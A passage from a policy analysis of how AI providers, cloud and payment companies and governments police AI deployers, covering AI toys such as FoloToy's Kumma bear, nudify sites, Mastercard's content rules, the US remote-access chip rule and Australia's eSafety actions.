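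FoloToy might also reach GPT-5.1 through a reseller. ByteDance said in early 2024 that Coze used OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft, though it is unclear whether that arrangement still existed when FoloToy moved there. If so, OpenAI and FoloToy could both be telling the truth, since OpenAI would have closed FoloToy's account while FoloToy kept using its model through another company. The model's age doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 available through the API after removing it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

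OpenAI could investigate this fairly cheaply. An employee could buy a bear, select GPT-5.1, say a sentence that nobody else is likely to say, and search the company's stored requests for it. A match would identify the account. Finding no match would prove less, because OpenAI doesn't store every customer's traffic and may not hold records for a model that Microsoft hosts. OpenAI did not explain to Mashable how the option could appear to work.

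When R.J. Cross of PIRG retested the Kumma bear in December, it deflected the questions about fetishes and matches that it had answered before. Cross called this "kind of the bare minimum". FoloToy credits its own stricter content rules, while Landymore suspects that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with a newer model. The retest can't separate the two effects. FoloToy had also read the questions in PIRG's report, so the bear's good answers to them are weak evidence of how it would handle others.

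It is just as hard to tell why FoloToy stopped selling its bear. PIRG's report and OpenAI's suspension came a day apart, and the publicity from the report alone might have been enough.

If the bear really does run on Coze, suspending FoloToy also meant that OpenAI's classifiers no longer monitor what it tells children. ByteDance now has that role, if it has any classifiers for this purpose. Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* reports that FoloToy had told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's free filtering tools. That made OpenAI's monitoring the only outside check on the conversations. The evidence so far, though, suggests that PIRG, not the monitoring, prompted OpenAI to act.

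### Other deployers that lost a model

In an earlier case that also followed press coverage, OpenAI suspended Delphi, an American startup that makes chatbots in the likeness of real people, in January 2024 over a bot that impersonated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The bot told visitors it was a chatbot, but OpenAI's policies still forbade it (TechForge, 2024). According to the *Washington Post*, the campaign group behind the bot had already asked Delphi to switch it to open-source models, and Delphi took it down only after the suspension. Delphi had other chatbots, so losing its OpenAI account would have harmed it more than losing this one.

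In January 2025 OpenAI cut off an engineer who had posted videos of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired in response to spoken instructions to an OpenAI model. The engineer was a hobbyist and had no customers. OpenAI said it had found the violation itself and told him to stop before reporters asked about it.

Foreign deployers have also lost access because of who owns them. In November 2025 Trae, ByteDance's coding tool, stopped offering Claude to its users outside China, two months after Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models. Programmers who preferred Claude had a reason to leave, but Trae continued with models from other companies.

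A provider can't cut off a product if it can't find the account behind it. In December 2025 PIRG reported that a toy rabbit made by the company Alilo discussed sexual fetishes after about twenty minutes. The rabbit's packaging and manual said it used ChatGPT. OpenAI told NBC News that it was investigating and that Alilo was not a customer. Either the packaging was false or Alilo was reaching the model through one of OpenAI's customers, which OpenAI would have had to identify before it could cut off the toy.

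Sometimes even a product's maker is unknown. In November 2026 the BBC tested a £75 plush toy sold online in Britain as My Baby Bunny. When asked to define the word "sexual", the toy responded as though the reporter had threatened to harm herself, according to Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several possible manufacturers, but could not find out who made it. The toy is also called Doubao, the name of ByteDance's chatbot, but at best this hints at which model it uses. A provider that wanted to suspend the maker would have had to start with this limited information.

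### Microsoft's lawsuit

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia for abusing its Azure OpenAI service. It said they had gained unauthorised access to customers' accounts and that members of the group had sold this access to others. Users then made images that Microsoft's rules forbid, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent.

The accounts belonged to innocent businesses, so terminating them would not have solved this problem. Microsoft could close the security holes and restore its customers' control of their accounts, but the group could look for other accounts.

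The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and that some members began blaming one another. The seizure also helped Microsoft identify people, and in February 2025 the company amended its complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, but it did not name them because of possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer its evidence to law enforcement in several countries.

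An American judgment for damages would be about as hard to collect in Iran as the Greek fine against Clearview was in New York. The court could act against the website more easily, because it had power over the site without having to reach the people who ran it. Microsoft used the lawsuit mainly to gather evidence and take away the group's tools.

The case is a weak precedent for ordinary deployers because Microsoft relied on laws against computer intrusion and racketeering, among others. A toymaker that pays for its own account and lets its bear say terrible things has breached a contract without breaking into any computer system. Suing FoloToy would have cost OpenAI far more than suspending it, and probably would not have kept Kumma off the market any longer.

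### When the threat is enough

Most deployers never lose their access, so the larger effect of these penalties, if there is one, is on companies that want to avoid them. A simple condition, which follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, shows when the threat should work. Let *p* be the chance that a provider cuts off a deployer that breaks the rules, *L* the deployer's loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of complying. A deployer that cares only about money complies when

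*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose proper age checks, filters and testing would cost a deployer $50,000, and a deployer without them has a 20% chance of losing access to its model. If it earns $40,000 a month and would need ten months to recover, a cutoff would cost it $400,000. Its expected loss is 20% of that, or $80,000, so complying is cheaper.

Now suppose a rival offers a model that is nearly as good. The deployer loses $40,000 from being offline for one month and spends another $60,000 on engineering and testing. Its total loss falls to $100,000 and its expected loss to $20,000, so it saves $30,000 on average by ignoring the rules.

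| Deployer's position | Chance of a cut-off | Loss if cut off | Expected loss | Cost of complying | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good substitute | 20% | $400,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Ready substitute | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Ready substitute, better detection | 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

If the chance of a cut-off is 20%, the threat works only if the deployer would lose more than $250,000. If it would lose $100,000, the chance has to exceed 50%. When deployers can easily switch to a substitute and so lose less from a cut-off, a provider can compensate by catching more offenders, but it would have to catch more than half of them.

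The condition assumes that a deployer that follows the rules never loses access. If the provider mistakenly cuts off honest deployers with probability *q*, complying lowers the risk only from *p* to *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*. For the deployer with $400,000 to lose, if *q* is 10%, complying lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points. That saves an expected $40,000, which is less than the $50,000 that complying costs. Mistaken cutoffs therefore hurt honest deployers and also make the threat less effective against dishonest ones.

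Nobody outside the providers knows the value of *p*. It must vary a lot between products, since it is much higher for a deployer that appears in a PIRG report than for one that no journalist ever tests. OpenAI may also be lowering it. Mashable found that customers need OpenAI's written permission to disclose that they use its technology, although developers may name a specific model. Cross objected that this makes it harder for parents and regulators to know what is in a toy. It also makes it harder for them to report a bad toy to OpenAI.

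FoloToy's loss may have been close to the smaller figure in the example. The company has not published its sales, but if it sold 100 bears a day at $99 each, ten days without sales would have cost it $99,000 in revenue. FoloToy chose to stop selling for those ten days, so only some of the loss came from OpenAI's suspension.

Yet FoloToy made Kumma safer, at least on the questions PIRG had asked, even though it could use another provider. The condition leaves out the damage that publicity does to a brand, which switching models doesn't repair. For a company that sells to parents under its own name, this damage could be worse than anything a provider can do to it. An anonymous seller like the one behind My Baby Bunny can escape the damage by selling under a new name.

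### How easy it is to switch

The loss has probably shrunk for many products, because deployers now have good alternatives that the large American providers don't control. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

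The chairs consider this trend a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work, so they have some reason to emphasise how far it has gone. But the companies they cite could afford to rent American models and chose Chinese ones anyway. If an open-weight model is good enough for a company the size of Airbnb, it should also be good enough for a toymaker whose bear chats about dinosaurs.

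The same report warns that removing Chinese models later would take years, which suggests that switching isn't always easy. The difficulty depends on how the deployer built its product. A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own data and adjusted hundreds of instructions to suit it has a lot to redo. FoloToy, by contrast, offers a menu of models. It says that its toys do not rely on any single provider by default and that its safety rules sit in a separate layer. This is sensible engineering, but it also leaves any single provider with little leverage over the company.

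A deployer that no provider will serve can still run an open-weight model on rented chips. In the earlier example, the companion app with 1,000 users paid about $20 a day for its model. If it switched to a small open-weight model and rented two chips to handle the evening rush, at $2 an hour each, it would pay $96 a day. That is $76 more than before, or about $28,000 a year. Even with setup costs, the total would probably stay well below the $250,000 at which a 20% chance of a cut-off begins to deter a deployer. The company that rents out the chips could also refuse to serve the app if it knew what the app did.

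The usual reply is that the best models remain closed and some products need them. Users of a companion app may not notice the difference between two models, but a company that pays for an AI agent to rewrite a million lines of code will notice if the agent fails halfway. Suppose a deployer with such a product earns $2 million a year and would lose a quarter of it by moving to a weaker model. A 20% chance of losing that $500,000 in the first year alone is an expected loss of $100,000, twice the cost of complying, so the threat of being cut off still gives this deployer a reason to comply.

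That advantage is real but not secure, even in technical fields. Cursor's maker is on the House chairs' list, and it sells to programmers, who are among the most demanding users of AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model on one independent index on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, but the model still scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%, The Next Web reported in October. A customer that fails OpenAI's or Anthropic's vetting for cybersecurity work can now download a model with much of the same ability.

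American export controls could widen the gap again. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But anyone who had already downloaded Moonshot's models would keep them. Slower releases would therefore matter to deployers that need next year's best model, but would hardly affect the maker of a talking toy bear.

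A toymaker may find it harder to replace a shop than a model. Ulanoff (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, that Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing strict checks on future ones. A toy removed from Amazon loses that sales channel whichever model it runs on. FoloToy would still have its own website, through which it sells Kumma.

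## What cloud, hosting and payment companies show

FoloToy could replace its AI model within days, but it also needs a host for its website and a way to take card payments. Companies that sell those services have been dropping customers for much longer than AI providers. How far their experience applies to AI depends on how much each company sees of its customers' activity, how precisely it can intervene, how easily they can replace it, and what the law requires of it.

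| Company | What it sees | What it can withhold | How hard it is to replace | Main legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of requests and answers | One answer, one user's access, or the whole account | Often easy, if another model is good enough | Sanctions; few duties to know ordinary customers |
| Cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft | Bills, storage and computing used; it usually promises not to read the content | One service or the whole account | Slow for a customer with a lot of data | Sanctions; in the EU, responding to notices of illegal content |
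| Delivery and security network, such as Cloudflare | Traffic to and from a website | Service to the whole site | Quick, but few rivals can stop a large attack | Sanctions; lighter duties than a host's |
| Card network, such as Mastercard | The seller, the amount and the type of business | The seller's ability to take cards | Very hard, because there are few networks | Sanctions; the banks in the network must identify sellers and watch for money laundering |

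A model provider can see more of what its customers do than cloud, hosting or payment companies can, and can control them more precisely, but it is also among the easiest of these companies to replace. Only payment companies have long had legal duties to identify their customers and watch for crime.

### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200 and describes vast quantities of daily intercepts from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

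Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the ministry's contract already contained the rule. But Microsoft had also promised not to look at what its customers store. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had opened none of the ministry's content. They worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out under its privacy commitments.

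An outsider also prompted OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, but the bear's conversations passed through OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could have searched them. Microsoft had given up that option by contract. An AI provider that agrees to store none of a customer's requests is closer to Microsoft's position and depends more on journalists and whistleblowers.

Microsoft withdrew only the services it linked to the surveillance and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch called the withdrawal an important first step.

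It is less clear how much the unit lost. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* reports that intelligence sources told the Guardian the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions about this. Seven weeks is also a long warning for a customer that wants to copy its files. A provider that reviews a case carefully before acting gives the customer time to leave, which matters most when the customer has a lot of data to move.

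No government had ordered Microsoft to act. Smith presented the decision as a company's choice about whom to serve, writing that "Microsoft is not a government or a country."

### A refinery loses its data for a few days

Two months earlier, Microsoft, a US company, had suspended services to the Indian company Nayara Energy because of EU sanctions, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported. Nayara runs a refinery in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, which the EU had put on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025.

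Nayara said on 28 July that it could not reach its data. It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to S&P Global, and asked the Delhi High Court to order the services restored. It relied on India's arbitration law, which lets a court temporarily protect one side during arbitration. The court issued a notice to Microsoft the same day. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, WorldECR (2025) reported. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service running, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

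Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025) reported that Nayara withdrew its petition and that the court left it free to return. In both accounts, Microsoft restored the services before any judge had ruled on whether it had interpreted the sanctions correctly.

EU sanctions disrupted Nayara, a company in India, within ten days, although India does not enforce them. Greece achieved nothing comparable against Clearview in three years, because Clearview, unlike Nayara, did not depend on a company with a large business in Europe.

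But Microsoft also has a large business in India, where Nayara could take it to court. Informist names Microsoft's Indian subsidiary as the defendant. A gatekeeper that operates in many countries can be pressured in each of them, including by its customers. A small deployer in Belize would find it harder to sue, because its provider probably has no office there and the deployer may not be able to afford a lawyer. It would also get less sympathy than a company that owns about 8% of India's refining capacity.

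### Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms

Cloudflare speeds up websites and shields them from attacks that flood them with traffic. In August 2022 campaigners pressed it to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment of individuals, many of them transgender. On 31 August Cloudflare publicly defended its policy of protecting even sites it found repugnant. It had dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019, and said that authoritarian governments had then asked it far more often to drop human rights organisations.

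Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms anyway. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that threats on the forum had become an immediate danger to human life and that the police were moving too slowly.

Cloudflare controlled only the traffic to the site, so it could not remove a single threatening thread. A host might have been able to delete the thread, and an AI provider can refuse a single request. Cloudflare was therefore cautious partly because it could only act against the whole site, and a model provider has less excuse for such caution. The worry about authoritarian governments still applies to model providers, because a company that has dropped one customer can no longer tell a government that it never drops customers.

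The block also failed to close Kiwi Farms. *No Easy Way Out*, by Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson, tracked the forum's traffic as several other companies cut it off too. The forum suffered outages for several weeks, and some of its users moved to Telegram. The campaigners then lost interest, the forum found other suppliers, and its users came back. So even a coordinated refusal by several companies may have to last for months to work.

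### Who serves the undressing websites

A "nudify" website uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Most sites target women, and schoolboys in many countries have used them on classmates. The sites' operators are AI deployers, and many are hard to trace. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that clusters of connected operators often share hosting and branding, and spread their operations across jurisdictions in ways that help them evade enforcement.

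These tools typically build on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, so usually no model provider can cut them off. Stopping them depends on the companies that supply their other services, which makes these sites a good test of what infrastructure companies do about deployers that a regulator can't reach.

Santiago Lakatos published the main study, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, in July 2025 with Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Lakatos and a colleague reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand to learn how they made money and advertised. They also inspected the sites' source code and used data from outside website-tracking services to identify the sites' suppliers.

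Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites (73%), and 53 sites (62%) let visitors log in with a Google account. Some sites took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

Source code can be slightly misleading about where a site is hosted, because the site may load a small file from a large company's network but be hosted elsewhere. The sample also contained only sites that were online. The study would have missed any sites that Amazon had forced offline permanently, so it can't show how often these companies act against sites.

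Cloud, hosting and payment companies were serving dozens of sites whose purpose was clear from the home page. A website that offers to undress people in photographs can be recognised without a classifier, whereas a teenager's gradual isolation is hard to detect in a companion app's traffic. These companies have so many customers that they mostly wait for complaints, and a complaint about one site does nothing about the next one. When the misconduct is this visible, the failure to stop it probably has more to do with incentives and staffing than with how much the company can see.

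Publicity did not change much in the following months. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) looked at ten leading sites, which together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. Five used Cloudflare and six offered Google log-in. The Cloudflare share is lower than in the earlier sample and the Google share is about the same, but the second sample was small, covered only the biggest sites and did not count Amazon's services, so it can't establish a trend.

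The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched again in March 2026 and found 181 sites, with an average of about 40 million unique visitors a month over the winter. Of the 163 that British users could open, two checked ages properly. Its researchers found one improvement, in Apple's and Google's app stores. Nudify apps that had come up readily in March no longer appeared for the same searches in June, which suggests that both companies had removed them. App stores have a regular occasion to check apps because they approve each one before it goes on sale, but web hosts have no such occasion to check sites.

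### How a card rule travels

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's scan also detected Stripe on 25 of the 181 sites, Square on 39 and PayPal on 20. The institute did not test whether payments through them worked, and it found no evidence that the payment companies knew their services were on the sites.

The researchers followed the payments on 28 sites more closely and found card options that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The buyer sees a normal card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency, so the bank may see only a purchase from a currency dealer. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's stores. One site with more than a million visits a month recruited people to receive money through their personal Venmo or Cash App accounts and pass it on, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

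Nobody would build such a system if it were easy to open an ordinary card account. Card networks have strict rules for sexual content, and these rules apply in almost every country without any country having to pass a law.

In December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, whose owner had its headquarters in Luxembourg and its main offices in Montreal. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard had blocked their cards on the site. Days later, Pornhub removed most of its roughly 13.5 million videos because it had not verified the people who uploaded them.

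After this episode, Mastercard adopted a general rule, which it announced in April 2021 and applied from 15 October. A site that sells adult content has to verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads it or appears in it, and keep proof of their consent. It also has to review material before publication and deal with complaints within seven business days.

Mastercard has contracts with banks, which in turn have contracts with the sites, so it has no direct contract with most of these sites. If a site in Belize breaks the rule, Mastercard can penalise the site's bank, which will pass the cost on to the site or close its account. So a bank in Cyprus may enforce a New York company's rule against a site in Belize for the benefit of someone in Greece.

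Card networks back their flow-down clauses with fixed penalties. A model provider's flow-down clause is weaker, because a deployer that fails to impose the provider's rules on its users may face no consequences. A provider could copy the card networks by charging its resellers a fixed penalty for each deployer they should have refused.

A model provider could not copy the market position of Visa and Mastercard, which handle most card payments outside China. A seller that loses both has to ask its customers to pay by an unfamiliar method, and many will give up. A deployer cut off by OpenAI and Anthropic still has plenty of other models to choose from.

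This kind of power also hurts lawful businesses. In August 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Mastercard's rule was depriving adult performers of a legal living. The performers had no say in the rule, and a bank that finds the paperwork too troublesome can refuse to serve the whole industry. Nudify sites found ways around the rule. It most burdened the sellers that wanted to comply, though it also made the others less convenient to pay.

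### Cloud companies as the government's eyes

In all these cases, the companies had tools for policing customers but used them irregularly, often after bad publicity. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper by Lennart Heim, Janet Egan and six colleagues, instead proposes giving cloud companies a defined role as intermediaries between the government and AI developers. It builds on Egan and Heim's earlier plan for customer checks.

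The job has four parts. The company would secure the models and machines in its data centres against theft and attack. It would keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, so that the government knows which developers exist. It would check what customers tell it about their work. And it would enforce the rules, by refusing or stopping service if necessary.

Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company can verify a good deal about its customers' activity without reading their code, using data it already has for billing and maintenance. In their view, the most important facts are whether the customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation it has used.

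Suppose a customer says it runs a chatbot. A chatbot's chips are busy in the evening and quieter at night, and most work independently. If the customer's 8,000 chips instead run at full power day and night for six weeks, with heavy traffic between them, the customer is probably training a large model. The cloud company can also estimate the size of the run. Six weeks is about 3.6 million seconds, so at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the 10^26 at which the US government then wanted reports.

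A developer can evade the rule by dividing its work among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small job, or by renting in a country without the rule. The paper says governments must coordinate internationally to prevent this, which is correct but difficult. It also accepts that customers will lose some privacy under more oversight, and tries to limit the loss by concentrating on very large users.

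Like other rules based on the amount of computing, the scheme would miss a nudify site, which needs only a few chips.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, has issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent out advanced American chips. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is the nearest thing yet to such a scheme.

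For years, Chinese companies that could not buy these chips could rent them elsewhere. The Bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law therefore did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from installing Nvidia chips and renting them to a company in Shenzhen. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a perceived "cloud loophole", a gap in the Bureau's powers that the House's remote-access bill would close.

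The Bureau of Industry and Security worked around the gap by regulating the chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers them knowing they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers significant computing power. The Bureau decides each application individually.

The customers in question are companies with headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore treated like the Shenzhen company, wherever the subsidiary's staff and servers are.

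This test has applied to chip shipments since November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), and the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force. The November rule extends it from companies that receive chips to companies that rent them.

**How much is significant.** The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and it takes about 760 of them to pass the threshold. The newer and faster B200 scores about 36,000, so it takes about 330.

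A customer that rents 760 H100s at $2 an hour each pays $13 million a year, which is a lot but far less than the largest customers pay. The chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations if they ran continuously at the speed used above. The rule therefore covers much smaller users than the old proposal for training reports would have. It still doesn't cover the companion app with 1,000 users, which needs two chips.

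**Linked data centres.** Data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 500 H100s, which score 7.9 million, to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. At a linked site it owns in Indonesia, the operator rents another 300, which score 4.7 million, to a reseller whose only customer is a company in Hong Kong. Neither deal passes the threshold alone, but together they score about 12.7 million.

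The preamble uses both "an entity" and "companies", so it is unclear whether separate customers' shares should be added together. Morrison Foerster treats the method of aggregation as an issue that companies may want to raise in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Until the Bureau answers, a careful operator will add the shares together. It will also ask the reseller who its customers are, because the rule covers indirect access.

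The duty applies only to someone who has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but American export regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness if a person has deliberately avoided the facts. An operator probably doesn't protect itself, then, by never asking who owns a Singapore company with a Shenzhen telephone number.

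The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local universities and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. The operator therefore has to check new customers as they sign up and notice when an existing one changes owners or rents more.

Data centres that were already serving such customers when the Bureau published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't get one may face "future export restrictions". The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or videos for viewers, because it considers them less dangerous.

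According to its summary, the rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership. The summary doesn't prescribe a form or list the documents to collect. But to apply the headquarters test and the threshold, an operator has to find each customer's ultimate parent and know how much that parent's subsidiaries rent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already told chip exporters in June to trace their customers' beneficial owners, wherever those customers operate, and foreign cloud companies now need to do much the same.

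Many cloud and hosting companies will have some practice at checking customers. A rule in the Federal Register of 15 January (2026) made certain chip sales to China conditional on "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) said data centres were expected to carry out due diligence in exchange for access to controlled technology.

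That exchange gives the rule force abroad. A fine might be hard to collect from a Malaysian data centre, but the data centre will want next year's chips, and the United States can refuse them. The data centre is now in the same position as Mastercard's bank in Cyprus, which checks its customers because it needs to keep its own supplier.

The arrangement will last as long as the data centre has no good substitute for American chips. It also serves only the purpose for which the Bureau of Industry and Security designed it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives that purpose as stopping companies from using third countries to avoid existing restrictions on American technology. Like the earlier American proposals, the rule does not require a data centre to ask what a customer's product does to its users.

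## When a government directs the provider

Governments can work through the companies that own data centres, as the November chip rule does, but they also work through the companies that run AI models. A government can ask a provider for a favour, make it change its terms, punish people who break those terms, or order it to cut customers off. The stronger the method, the more likely it is to hurt deployers that have followed every rule.

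### Asking

In late June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after the US government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes this as a request to limit the model to vetted partners. Such a request gives deployers little to challenge. A developer in Singapore who had planned to build on GPT-5.6, for example, would only have found that they weren't among the approved customers.

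OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but Anthropic's two newest models had recently gone offline because of an order from the same government, so refusing would have looked risky. Axios called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

American law limits this kind of pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for the government. New York's financial regulator had allegedly pushed insurers and banks, which are gatekeepers like model providers, to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. Officials may still try to persuade a company, and outsiders can rarely tell persuasion from coercion when the conversation is private.

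In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If American officials disliked the output of a Singapore company's app and pressured its model provider, the company would probably have to rely on the provider or the app's American users to object on First Amendment grounds.

### Australia and Hugging Face

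Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can back its requests with legal powers under the Online Safety Act. The Act lets it enforce industry codes and standards that require online companies to take meaningful steps against the worst material, including child sexual abuse material. It can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for a breach.

In late 2025 the regulator used these powers against the makers of "nudify" tools and against a company that distributes the models behind them. In September it formally warned a British company whose three nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The services had advertised a "schoolgirl" option and had featured in cases at Australian schools. The company then blocked Australian users.

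The regulator also approached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models for download. Hugging Face cannot switch off the open-weight models behind most nudify sites once someone has downloaded them, but it controls one of the main places to get them. eSafety therefore compares hosts like Hugging Face with app stores and calls them "gatekeepers".

According to eSafety, Australians had downloaded models from platforms such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. After the regulator raised concerns about compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms of service. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use the models they upload to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, through a user's report or its own safety work, it must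 enforce the terms. If it doesn't, eSafety can take action against the company.

A provider can normally choose whether to punish a breach of its usage policy. The Australian arrangement makes enforcing this private contract a legal duty. It also extends well beyond Australia, because the new terms cover all account holders. A hobbyist in Belize who uploads a model takes on an obligation that came from an Australian regulator, even though Australia would struggle to fine him.

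Because a company's duty begins only when it becomes aware of a breach, the arrangement gives it a reason not to look, much as the 1995 Prodigy decision did for message boards. eSafety's account gives no figure for models removed, so it is hard to judge how far the new terms have reduced the supply. Because the terms concern children and terrorism, they apply to a tool for undressing adult women only because of the risk that someone will use it on a child.

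Direct enforcement against nudify services has gone better than the Clearview cases suggest. In 2026 eSafety gave another service, which had 50,000 visits a month from Australia, 14 days to introduce age checks. That service and two associated ones then restricted Australians' access, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*. eSafety can also act through search engines, another gatekeeper, by issuing them notices to delist a site that ignores its directions.

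Such a service loses fairly little by leaving Australia if most of its customers live elsewhere. The British company's three services have since relaunched under a new owner, with changes. A national block also does not protect schoolgirls in Greece, whereas a change in Hugging Face's terms might.

### When a breach of terms can bring sanctions

Some US legislators want the government to penalize breaches of AI companies' terms. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. The bill is a response to distillation campaigns like those Anthropic reported in February.

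The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

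A breach of terms is therefore enough to make training an attack, even without a false account or hacking. Training that complies with the terms, or that the model's owner has expressly permitted, is never an attack. The same act can be an attack on one provider's model but not on another's, and a provider can change what counts as an attack by editing its terms. Anthropic's commercial terms let it do so with 30 days' notice.

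Suppose a tutoring company in Singapore buys 5,000 answers from a model, using its own name and card, and trains a small model on them. If the provider's terms forbid this, the company may have carried out a model extraction attack.

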